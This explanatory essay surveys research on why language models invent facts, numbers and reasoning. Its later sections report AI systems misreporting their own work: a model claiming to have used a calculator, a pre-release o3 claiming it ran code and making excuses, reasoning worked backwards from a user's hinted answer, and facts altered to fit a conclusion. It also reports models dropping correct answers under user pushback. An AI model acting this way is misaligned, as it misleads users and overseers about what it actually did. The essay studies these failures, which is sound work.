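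*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an informal follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a blunter example in which the model, prompted in Arabic, confidently put the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the recognition features still worked on this false fact, so they evidently don't depend on the stored fact being true.

Other researchers have looked more generally for signs of error in the model's internal state. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides false answers into those with little connection to the subject and those that come from a strong but misleading association with it. The model produces the second type through much the same internal process as correct recall. On these errors, internal detectors for LLaMA models scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen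 correct answer. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so some of the detectors were no better than chance. Crediting Karpathy with a famous deep-learning paper and placing *Daindreth's Assassin* second in its series both seem to be errors of association.

Ferrando and colleagues did find a separate feature with some information about the answer itself. In an older Gemma chat model, it tended to be more active just before wrong answers than just before right ones. It also activated on ordinary text about undisclosed causes and unknown reasons. Its AUROC for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones was 0.73, which is better than guessing, but a chatbot that refused to answer whenever the feature was active would still give many wrong answers and withhold many right ones.

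A wrong title doesn't prove that the model lacks the right one. *Inside-Out* (2025) found cases in which a model reliably scored the correct answer above the wrong ones but didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts. DeLong's chatbot may have stored *Daindreth's Outlaw* and failed to retrieve it. *Outrider* shares its first syllable with *Outlaw*, as we might expect from partial recall, but a single answer isn't enough to confirm that explanation.

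Newer models recognise far more names. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on public figures. The models recognised nearly all of them, including those with relatively few page views, and gave the right gender and age more than 97% of the time. They also matched slightly misspelt names to the right person, whereas "Michael Joordan" had activated the unknown feature in the small Gemma model. The study didn't examine the models' internal features, so it doesn't show whether they use a mechanism like Claude 3.5 Haiku's. If they do, it would mark almost every public figure as known and so prevent few invented answers about them. The remaining errors would mostly concern obscure details of familiar people.

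### Hallucination neurons and the urge to comply

Models also invent facts when no familiar name could have switched off a refusal, so recognition can't explain every case. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked models who manufactures "volor pri octacap", a medicine that doesn't exist. They attribute the invented answers to over-compliance, a general tendency to give users what they ask for even at the expense of the truth.

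The researchers looked at individual neurons instead of features. They collected correct and hallucinated answers to trivia questions from six models and trained simple classifiers to use neuron activity to tell them apart. The training favoured classifiers that used few neurons, and fewer than 0.1% of each model's neurons were enough. On trivia questions, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, against 56% to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. On made-up subjects, accuracy was 97% for Llama 3.3 70B but 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, worse than chance.

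Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises in questions, such as that a cat has feathers, to abandon correct answers when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. The trend wasn't steady in every model, and very strong amplification may disrupt a model in ways largely unrelated to compliance. Still, the recognition account alone gives no reason to expect these effects.

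An independent test supports the detection result better than the causal one. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Their classifiers also detected hallucinated answers, very well on biomedical questions but only modestly on general web questions. Silencing the chosen neurons barely changed accuracy, which fell from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia in one model and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions in the other.

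Silencing the "hallucination neurons" lowered accuracy, but accuracy alone can't show whether the models invented less. The judging rule counted refusals as wrong, so a refusal scored no better than an invented answer and worse than a correct one.

The signal also seems to be spread over many neurons rather than confined to a small set that causes hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues identified 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, but 19 were closely correlated with neurons the classifier had not selected, and none appeared in all three sets.

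Both accounts can be partly right. A familiar name may weaken a refusal while a general pressure to comply pushes towards an answer. DeLong's question could have triggered both effects, since it named a real series and asked for a title.

### Two-step lookup and near neighbours

A question about the second volume also takes two steps. The model has to identify the series from the author and the word "Daindreth", and then retrieve the title of the second book in that series.

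Lindsey and colleagues studied a similar lookup with the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku completed it with "Austin" without writing any intermediate step. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the later step used whatever state the earlier one supplied. The model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which ran in parallel.

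Either step can go wrong. Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which conference the American football player Justin Bannan's college team belongs to. It answered the Big Ten. When they asked for the links behind this answer, it wrote that Bannan had played for Penn State and that Penn State is in the Big Ten. The second link is correct, but Bannan played for Colorado. They also imagine the opposite failure, in which a model correctly places the soccer player Luka Modrić at AC Milan but puts the club in the Spanish league instead of the Italian one.

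The model wrote the Bannan links after its answer, so they may not reflect how it reached that answer. In the Daindreth answer, the chatbot named a real book from the right series, which shows that it found the series but failed to match the titles to their numbers. The first and second volumes share almost everything except their number, including the author, the characters and the first word of the title, so it is easy to see how a model could confuse them.

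Sengupta and Wang observe that a wrong answer is often closely related to the right one. They asked the same Qwen model which major game in the *Assassin's Creed* series takes place in London. It first named *Black Flag*, then gave *Unity* as the main London game. *Unity* takes place in Paris, and the London game is its successor, *Syndicate*. DeLong's chatbot made the same kind of mistake when it named the first volume instead of the second.

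They didn't count how often wrong answers are neighbours, so the evidence for "often" is mainly examples. Their method, which uses the model's first guess to search for evidence, provides some indirect support. On 1,500 questions, it gave exactly the expected answer 20.2% of the time, against 17.3% for a standard search based on the question alone. This is consistent with many of the guesses being close to the truth, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

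A real title from the wrong place in a series can be harder to catch than an invented one. Someone who looks up *Daindreth's Champion* will find no such book by Wheatley, but a search for *Daindreth's Assassin* brings up a real book by the right author in the right series. A reader who only wants to confirm that the book exists may stop there, though they could find the mistake by checking the reading order on the same page.

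The search method works less well when the model has no useful guess to start from. In another of Sengupta and Wang's examples, Qwen couldn't recall which 1940 film an actor had appeared in, so it used a placeholder in place of the title. The search returned material about a different 1940 film, and Qwen linked the actor to that film.

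## Historical and official counts that do not match

On 4 August 2026, British fact checkers asked Google's Gemini how many migrants had arrived in the UK by small boat in the first half of the year. Gemini answered 12,210. According to TRT Haber, a Turkish news outlet, the fact checkers traced this number to a subtraction:

14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

From the start of the year to 1 August, 14,526 people arrived, including 2,316 in July. Subtracting the July figure from the total correctly gives 12,210, but that number covers January to June plus 1 August.

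The official figure for January to June was 11,884. It came from the Home Office, the British interior ministry, and it had been public for a month, as Eastern Eye's *Sharp fall in Channel migrant crossings as government steps up crackdown* (2026) shows. Gemini's answer was therefore 326 too high. Adding July's arrivals to the official figure gives 14,200 by the end of July, so if the totals are consistent, 326 people arrived on 1 August alone. Gemini needed to take them away as well:

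14,526 − 2,316 − 326 = 11,884

The gap was the total up to 31 July. Gemini used the total for one day later, as if the two were the same.

A longer subtraction gives the right answer because its dates match. In 2025, 41,472 people arrived by small boat, 19,982 of them in the first half, which leaves 21,490 for the second half. The official total for the 12 months to June 2026 is 33,374. Subtracting 21,490 from that total leaves 11,884 again for the first half of 2026.

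The question was one of 22 that the fact-checking charity Full Fact used in a test for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Its staff put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July. That makes about 7,700 answers if each chatbot answered each question once a day. The criteria were factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which covers balance on political questions and not amplifying misinformation.

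The chatbots answered many, but not all, of the questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive topics. This was better than in a trial earlier in the year, described in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Most models also got the small-boats figure right. Gemini's 12,210 is one answer from one day, so it can't show how often this kind of mistake happens, but it is an unusually useful example because anyone can redo the sum.

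### What a total depends on

A count such as 11,884 is correct only for a particular definition, cut-off date and rule for counting people who appear twice. Most people who ask for a total don't specify any of these.

In *How many people come to the UK via illegal entry routes?* (2026), the Home Office counts someone as a small-boat arrival if officials detect them on arrival, detect them in the Channel and bring them to the UK, or find them in the country and suspect that they arrived by small boat in the previous 72 hours. The count excludes people who arrive undetected and people whom the French authorities stop or take back to France.

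The cut-off date matters even more, because the total changes almost daily in summer. Two local news pages, Vibe 107.6's *Four migrants die after trying to cross English Channel* (2026) and This is The Coast (2026), reported running totals less than a fortnight apart, and the totals differ by more than 1,100. The table lists both totals next to the other figures a chatbot might find when asked how many people crossed the Channel "this year".

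| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 11,884 | Small-boat arrivals | January to June 2026 |
| 14,128 | Small-boat arrivals | 1 January to late July 2026 |
| 14,526 | Small-boat arrivals | 1 January to 1 August 2026 |
| 15,242 | Small-boat arrivals | 1 January to 9 August 2026 |
| 32,234 | Small-boat arrivals with a recorded nationality | July 2025 to June 2026 |
| 33,374 | All small-boat arrivals | July 2025 to June 2026 |
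| 38,086 | Detected arrivals by all illegal routes | July 2025 to June 2026 |

Every figure in the table is correct for its own row, but some may change. The Home Office warns in its *Weekly summary of small boat arrivals and preventions* (2026) that the running figures are provisional and can differ from the final statistics.

The statistics also count a person twice if officials detect them on two separate occasions. The published total of 33,374 is therefore the number of arrivals, not the number of different people, which could be lower and can't be determined from that total.

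The Home Office has no official estimate of the total number of people who enter the UK by illegal routes, because some are never detected. A chatbot that gave 38,086 as the total would be using a real count of something else. If it gave 45,000 to allow for undetected arrivals, it would be making the number up.

Language models easily get counts wrong because they learn from text in which many similar numbers follow nearly the same words, often without the date or definition that would distinguish them. Any five-digit number of about the right size looks plausible. A reader may notice an unfamiliar surname or book title, but hardly anyone can tell by looking that 12,210 is wrong and 11,884 is right.

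### Counting the US presidents

The same problem arises with a much smaller number. Donald Trump is the 47th president of the United States, but only 45 people have held the office. By convention, each unbroken period in office gets a number, however many terms it contains. Franklin Roosevelt won four elections in a row and has one number. Grover Cleveland has two, because he was the 22nd president from 1885 to 1889 and, after losing an election and winning the next, the 24th from 1893 to 1897. Trump is both the 45th and the 47th. So

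presidencies = people + returns to office after a gap

or 47 = 45 + 2.

Other definitions give different totals. There have been 60 presidential elections, and 40 different people have won one. Five other presidents (John Tyler, Millard Fillmore, Andrew Johnson, Chester Arthur and Gerald Ford) took over from a president who had died or resigned, and never won a presidential election.

People also confuse a president's official number with the number of people who have held the office. In his first inaugural address, in January 2009, Barack Obama said that 44 Americans had taken the presidential oath. He was the 44th president but the 43rd person to hold the office, because Grover Cleveland served two non-consecutive terms and is counted twice.

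Both counts also change over time, which adds to the confusion. In 2010, there had been 44 presidencies. By 2018, there had been 45 presidencies but only 44 people had been president, and by 2022 that number of people had risen to 45. A model trained on text from all three years learns from many sentences that say "44 presidents" or "45 presidents" and were correct under one definition but wrong under the other.

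A wrong total could lead a chatbot to invent names. In a hypothetical example, a user asks a chatbot to list the 47 men who have been president. The chatbot writes "Here are all 47" and starts a numbered list, naming each man once. The real names run out at line 45, leaving two lines to fill.

The model could honestly stop and explain that two presidents are counted twice. But a list introduced as having 47 entries usually has 47, so the text so far makes another name likely. The model might add Benjamin Franklin and Aaron Burr, who were famous Americans from about the right period but never president. A reader who checks the list by counting its lines will get 47 and think it is correct.

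The opposite error is also possible. If the model starts from the correct number of people, 45, but copies the official list, which lists Cleveland and Trump twice, it reaches line 45 with two entries left. It must then exceed its total or leave somebody out.

A current chatbot would probably list the presidents correctly, because the list is common in its training data. The risk of error should be greater for lists that few people have written down, such as the Daindreth titles, though nobody knows whether the expected number of volumes caused the chatbot to invent titles. The total and the list could also both be wrong for the same reason, such as gaps in the chatbot's knowledge of the subject.

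### When a remembered figure meets a different one

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" when the answer a model learned in training differs from the one in its prompt. Suppose a model has learned that 45 people have been US president, and a user pastes in a 2018 article that gives the number as 44. The model can answer 45, answer 44, or combine the two sources into a claim that neither supports, such as that 44 people have held 47 presidencies.

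No fixed rule for choosing between a model's figure and a source's figure works every time. Here the model should keep its own figure, because the article is out of date. In other cases the model's figure is outdated. A weekly payment for asylum seekers in the UK rose from £8.86 to £9.95 in June 2025, but several chatbots in the Full Fact test still gave the old rate more than a year later. A model trained on the old rate should use the new one as soon as it has access to a current official page.

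Early experiments found that some models relied too heavily on memorized information. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer to a question in a passage with another name of the same kind. Models trained to answer from a passage often ignored the new name and gave the original one.

Later models were easier to mislead. For *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou collected more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, each with an accompanying text. They altered the answers in the texts, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and gave the questions and altered texts to six leading models of the time. When a model could answer correctly without the text, it switched to the text's wrong answer more than 60% of the time. Models were less likely to switch when the altered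 value was far from the truth, and more likely when they were less confident in their original answers.

That is a reasonable way to treat evidence, but it does little to catch small errors. Gemini's 12,210 is less than 3% above the official figure. If a web page contained the same mistake, a model could not detect it from the size of the number alone.

A more recent experiment changed models' answers without giving them a document. Researchers at University College London and UNESCO tested 33 models on climate science, according to the Russian news article *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026). In one part, they asked 15 of the models to assess common misconceptions, such as the claim that CO₂ is not the main driver of climate change. Whether the user claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a sceptic made no difference to accuracy.

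After the user made several rounds of confident objections and counterarguments, accuracy had fallen by 30–35%, and all 15 models had become noticeably more likely to give way. In most cases where a model changed its answer, it did so after the first objection, "I don't think that's right", which contains no fact that could justify the change. A user who doubts a correct total may therefore get a different one without offering any figure of their own.

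The models in this experiment were judging claims, so the result doesn't measure how easily they would give up a remembered number. But it suggests that a model's second answer isn't more trustworthy than its first just because the user questioned the first.

A model may remember more than one figure for the same fact. In the same climate study, the researchers also asked their questions in 12 languages other than English, and the same model answered nearly half of them differently depending on the language. Full Fact found that answers also varied from day to day. On some days, several models correctly answered that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On other days they gave 2022, the year of the team's previous win.

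There is less evidence about merging. It can happen in the reasoning, as when Gemini combined totals with different cut-off dates. In principle it could also happen within a single number, because models write numbers in pieces, but none of these experiments tested for that. For example, a model that wrote one digit at a time could begin with the 14,5 of 14,526 and finish with the 28 of 14,128, producing 14,528, which would look like an official figure but appear in no source.

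### Real numbers attached to the wrong thing

*Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning* (Smink, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, uses the term "numerical scoping error" for mistakes like Gemini's, in which a model attaches a quantity to the wrong subject, period, unit, population, condition or source. The number 14,526 is real, but Gemini treated it as the total for a different date.

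Several other errors in the Full Fact test fit the definition. The asylum rate of £8.86 was correct for an earlier period. Some answers presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations, which is the same mistake with place instead of date. DeepSeek's statement on 15 September that Keir Starmer was still prime minister contained no number, but it was also out of date, because Andy Burnham had replaced him about two months earlier.

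To find out how common scoping errors are, Smink examined chains of thought from two tasks: checking claims that contain numbers, and answering numerical questions from text and tables. The models were given relevant evidence, so in principle they could look up what each number referred to.

| | Checking claims | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chains with a scoping error | 44.7% | 26.8% |
| Share of those errors that contributed to a wrong answer | 35.3% | 81.8% |
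| The two multiplied together | about 16% | about 22% |

The last row is a rough calculation that counts each affected chain once. It suggests that scoping errors did more damage in the question task, even though they were less common there. This is probably because a model can judge a claim correctly even when its number is slightly wrong. If the claim is that fewer than 13,000 people arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, a model that wrongly uses 12,210 will still correctly judge it true. If the task is to give the number itself, the same error makes the answer wrong.

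These percentages need some caution because they could come from samples as small as 38 chains for the claims and 41 for the questions, and they rest on human judgements about what caused a wrong answer. The thesis also mainly used small reasoning models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and larger ones may do better. Still, the models often made errors when they had the evidence they needed. Even with a source, a model can take a number without reading its row heading.

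The difference between a scoping error and an invented value is where the number comes from. The 2,316 that Gemini used was the real figure for July, and 14,526 was the real figure for the period up to 1 August. If Gemini had lacked a figure for July and written 2,300 because that seemed about right for a summer month, it would have invented a value, and nobody could have found a source for it. A single chain of thought can contain both kinds of mistake, and the final answer alone may not show which one made it wrong.

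Invented and mis-scoped numbers also need different checks. A search may expose an invented number, but a mis-scoped one, like a real title from the wrong place in a series, has a genuine source. To catch the mistake, the reader has to compare the source's date, place and definition with those in the question. If the model calculated the number, as it did with 12,210, the reader has to check every number used in the calculation this way.

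Smink built an automatic version of this check, in which a second language model sorts the numbers in the chain by whether they were taken from the supplied material, worked out from it, or drawn from the first model's memory. It then judges whether each number fits its context and how much it influenced the answer. Its verdicts agreed moderately well with those of human readers. For numbers that don't appear in the supplied material, however, the judge checks for correctness or plausibility, and plausibility is a poor test for an invented value because it is why the model produced that value.

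## Calculations that are written out but not carried out

Gemini did the small-boats subtraction correctly but used numbers from the wrong dates. A calculation can also fail when every number in the question is correct, because the model writes down a result it never worked out. For example, a worked solution might include the sentence "Computing this gives 0.8." If the model did no computation, it invented the 0.8, and the wording makes the number look calculated.

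Readers can rarely tell from the text alone that a model didn't carry out a calculation it wrote. Researchers therefore look at the model's internal activity, or change part of the question or the chain of thought and see what happens to the answer.

### A cosine the model could not compute

Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku compares a calculation that the model carried out with two that it only wrote out. In each, the model had to find a number, multiply it by 5 and round the result down.

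When the number was √0.64, the model's reasoning was faithful, meaning that it did the calculation it wrote out. The researchers' map of its features shows it finding that the square root of 64 is 8, which gives 0.8 and then 5 × 0.8 = 4.

They then replaced the square root with cos(23423), which the model can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and gave a value. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation behind that value, but they note that their map is incomplete, so they may have missed some computation. The model might, for example, have favoured likely values. The cosine curve flattens near its peaks and troughs, so about 41% of angles have a cosine above 0.8 or below −0.8, although those values make up only a fifth of the possible range. The model could therefore do better than a blind guess by choosing a value near 1 or −1, without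 calculating the cosine.

In the remaining version, the user mentioned having worked the problem out by hand and got 4. This time the researchers could see where the cosine came from. The model started from the user's answer and the knowledge that it would soon multiply by 5, and it worked backwards:

cosine needed = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

The chatbot then wrote the steps in the usual order, with 0.8 as the cosine and 5 × 0.8 = 4 as the result. To a reader, this looks like an independent check that agrees with the user. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78, which rounds down to 3. Because the floor function rounds down, any cosine from 0.8 to just under 1 would have given 4, but 0.755 is too low.

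To test the explanation, the researchers suppressed the features for the suggested 4, for the 5 or for dividing by 5, and the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to reach the new one. With the square root, a wrong suggestion caused some second-guessing, but the model still computed √64 = 8 and ended with the right answer. So the suggestion determined the result only where the model couldn't do the step itself.

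*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the study, points out that both cosine answers were wrong. Lindsey and colleagues chose these prompts because they suspected what they would find, and they couldn't explain why the model paid attention to the hint. But hints have a similar effect in less contrived tests. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints pointing to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. Reasoning models followed the hints and often left them out of their chains of thought. Anyone who wants a chatbot to check a calculation would do better not to mention their own result.

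### The right sum with the wrong explanation

A model's explanation of how it got an answer can be false even when the answer is correct. When asked for 36 + 59 in one word, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied 95. When asked how it got that answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens to get 9.

Lindsey and colleagues mapped how the model added 36 and 59, and found two groups of features but nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1. One group used rough values, "something near 36" and "something near 60", to estimate a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

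Nobody programmed this method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies in training, and that these are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The model learned to explain addition from the explanations people write. There is no reason why its explanation should match its method, and it has no obvious way to inspect its own arithmetic and correct the explanation.

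The same last-digit features were also active when no one had asked for a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, they helped the model predict the year of publication, because adding 36 to a year ending in 9, related to the journal's founding, gives a year ending in 5. Unlike in the cosine case, the model did the arithmetic here, though it wrote out no steps.

The model's false account of how it added 36 and 59 did no harm, because it came after the answer, which was correct. But it means that asking "how did you get that?" is a poor way to find an invented value, because a model can give the textbook method for a number it guessed as easily as for one it calculated.

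### Reasons fitted to an answer

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that a model generates after the conclusion has been established. This reasoning still appears before the answer, so the order of the text doesn't reveal it. To test for it, the researchers cut chains of thought short at successive sentences and asked for an answer each time. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the rest of the chain probably didn't affect it.

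Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same thing without cutting or editing the reasoning. They asked models pairs of yes/no questions whose correct answers must be opposites, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself, even if each chain of reasoning looks sensible alone.

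One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. It gave that answer in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have used the same fact to answer yes, but it wrote that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and answered no in 126 of 200 attempts.

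In other pairs the model changed the facts. It might give one release date for a film when asked whether the film came out later than another, and a different date when asked the question in reverse, so that both chains supported the same answer. Either date looks as if it was recalled from memory, but at least one was invented, apparently to suit the conclusion.

The study covered 4,834 pairs and 15 instruction-trained models from six developers, with 10 replies to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and it did worse on the version where that leaning pointed to the wrong answer. The table gives the rates for nine of the models. Where the paper doesn't give the number of pairs, it is calculated from the percentage.

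| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Number out of 4,834 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% | 652 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 359 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 316 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% | 2 |

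Earlier versions of the study reported rates from 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell mostly because the researchers removed ambiguous questions, where answering no to both in a pair could be defensible. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs, nearly 100, are still ambiguous, so the small differences at the bottom of the table mean little, though the large ones at the top are harder to dismiss. When the researchers took more samples from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria.

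The changed facts might have a more innocent explanation: rewording a question could lead the model to recall a different date, and its written reasoning would then faithfully follow from that date. This could account for many of the cases, because in the typical model 52% of unfaithful pairs involved changed facts and no change of argument. Arcuschin and colleagues think it is unlikely to be the full explanation. In another 18% of pairs, the model used the same facts but argued differently, as Gemini did about the salt flat. They could also detect part of the bias in the model's internal state before it wrote any reasoning. They say they haven't settled which causes which.

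Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less faithful when its thinking limit rose from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. At the lower limit, at least one of its ten replies gave no definite answer on 27.1% of the questions, often because it lacked the information. This fell to 6.5% at the higher limit, where the researchers found that the longer chains sometimes ended with hallucinated reasons for a yes or a no. For about 80% of the unfaithful pairs at the higher limit, the model had declined to answer at least once at the lower limit. In those cases, the extra reasoning seems to have led the model to invent an argument instead of declining.

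The researchers found a related fault in proofs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking turned off, was asked for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive whole numbers. It found one for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 2 + 12 = 14, and 14 isn't four times a square. It then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" no solution exists for any n of 2 or more. The conclusion is correct, but the model had tried a single case and no examination appears anywhere in the reply. When the researchers showed the same model this step in a new chat, it judged the deduction invalid.

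### Code that never ran

A model can also claim that a tool did the missing calculation. *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, published in April 2025 by the non-profit research lab Transluce, tested a version of OpenAI's o3 that could not run code but often told users that it had. When a user asked for a prime number, the model claimed to have generated and tested one in Python. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model said it had made a copying mistake instead of saying that it had not run a test. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside the chat.

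Testers of Deep research had noticed the same fault, but here the model also made excuses for it. Transluce offers one reason for the excuses that is specific to reasoning models. Their chains of thought are usually removed from the conversation before the user's next message. A model asked how it found a number may therefore have no record of its method and have to produce an explanation from the answer alone, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36 + 59. Transluce also found false claims of this sort in other OpenAI models, more often in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models.

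Unlike the earlier version, the o3 released to the public could use Python, web browsing and other tools in its chain of thought, according to its system card (OpenAI, 2025). Given the same request for a prime number, it could have run the test instead of only describing it. OpenAI has since taken o3 out of production, so neither version shows how often the chatbots of late 2026 report runs that never happened. Tools help only when the model calls them, and a user can turn a tool off, a call can fail, or the model can answer without making one. The useful evidence of a run is a record of the code and its output, because a model can write "I ran this" without running anything.

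### Evidence that models do the working

It would be wrong to conclude that chains of thought are mostly decoration. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for short arithmetic problems. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) One of their problems is

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

and the models, which had seen three worked examples, wrote out every stage: B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + 5, A = 6. All the values were single digits, and the models solved these problems almost every time.

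To find out when a model had computed that B was 5, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from the model's internal state at one point in the text. The researchers trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no sums with them, so a probe couldn't succeed just by memorising that 2 + 3 is 5.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes on the question, before any reasoning, got the final answer A right 17.9% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits. Once the model was writing its chain, the probes got A right at least 97% of the time. The values also became readable in the order the calculation required them, each a few tokens before it appeared in the text. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

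A probe can show that a value is present without showing that the model uses it, so Kudo and colleagues also copied internal states from one problem into another. Replacing states in the chain of thought could change the final answer to match the other problem, but replacing states in the question could not. The answer depended mostly on the latest steps. In another set of problems, they added a variable that the answer didn't need. The probes read it correctly at most 44% of the time, which suggests that the models didn't fully compute it.

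Probes could read B before the chain began about half the time, and two-thirds of the time in a larger Qwen model, so some of the easy computation happens before the chain. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value, the right one had often been readable a little earlier. In those cases the model had apparently computed the correct number but failed to write it, which is a different fault from inventing one.

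Kudo and colleagues' result fits with the cosine example because the tasks differ. Their problems were designed to require the chain, and the models could do the sum at every step, whereas the model in the cosine example couldn't calculate cos(23423). The questions about rivers and films needed little reasoning, and a leaning towards yes or no could decide the answers in advance. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, also used linear probes and found that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. This contradicts Kudo's result only if we expect models to handle all tasks in the same way.

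The two groups also mean different things by "faithful". Kudo and colleagues test whether the final answer depends on the written chain, not whether something earlier had shaped that chain. The backwards cosine would pass their test because the final 4 follows from the written 0.8, even though the 0.8 came from the user's 4.

How sure a model is before it reasons also matters. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers with and without a chain mostly agreed when the model already had a strong belief, but unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the belief was weak. This may be because a model with a firm and correct belief can give good reasons for it, while a model with only a slight leaning has to distort its reasons to support it. Model size may also matter. Chen, Plaat and van Stein found that, on GSM8K problems, transferring features from runs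 with a chain of thought to runs without one made the answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion weights but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

Given the full problem about James, a current chatbot probably does actually multiply 3 by 3 and then 9 by 60, because the steps are few and easy and nothing else in the prompt suggests an answer. The same assumption would probably be wrong for a 12-digit multiplication without a tool, or for a sum to which the user has already proposed an answer.

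### Copying the last number

Even if a model has worked out every step, it may not use those steps to produce its final answer. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested this on three small models with 1 to 2 billion weights, using GSM8K problems that each model had already solved. Liu edited the model's own chain of thought, added the marker that comes before the final answer, and let the model finish.

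With James's sprints, an edited chain might work out that 3 × 3 is 9 and that he runs 60 metres each time, but end with 450 instead of 540. A model that used the earlier steps could recover 540. These models mostly didn't:

| Chain of thought before the answer | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% correct | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Correct steps, but a wrong number at the end | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
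| Correct steps, cut off before the answer appears | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No chain at all | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

(The rows use slightly different sets of problems, and Gemma's score on unchanged chains is low partly because the test format clashed with its chat format.)

With the last number removed, Qwen could finish the calculation from the earlier steps two times in five, mostly on problems that needed only one more operation. But when the last number was replaced with a wrong one, Qwen nearly always repeated the wrong number. Liu leaves open whether the wrong number blocks the calculation or just provides an answer before the calculation does.

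Liu then left the correct answer in the chain and added a wrong number after it. Qwen and Llama gave the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time, but Gemma did so only 12% to 19% of the time. The wording around the number also mattered. Qwen copied it 77% of the time when it came in a phrase such as "actually it should be", 45% when it stood alone, and 21% when it followed the word "Note". So the copying depends on whether the number looks like an answer, as well as on its late position.

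In unedited replies, the final answer matched the last number in the chain 96% to 97% of the time. The match was nearly as close among wrong answers, which Liu treats as a sign of copying. This is weaker evidence than the edited chains provide, because a model that miscalculated would also end its chain with the wrong result and then repeat it as its answer.

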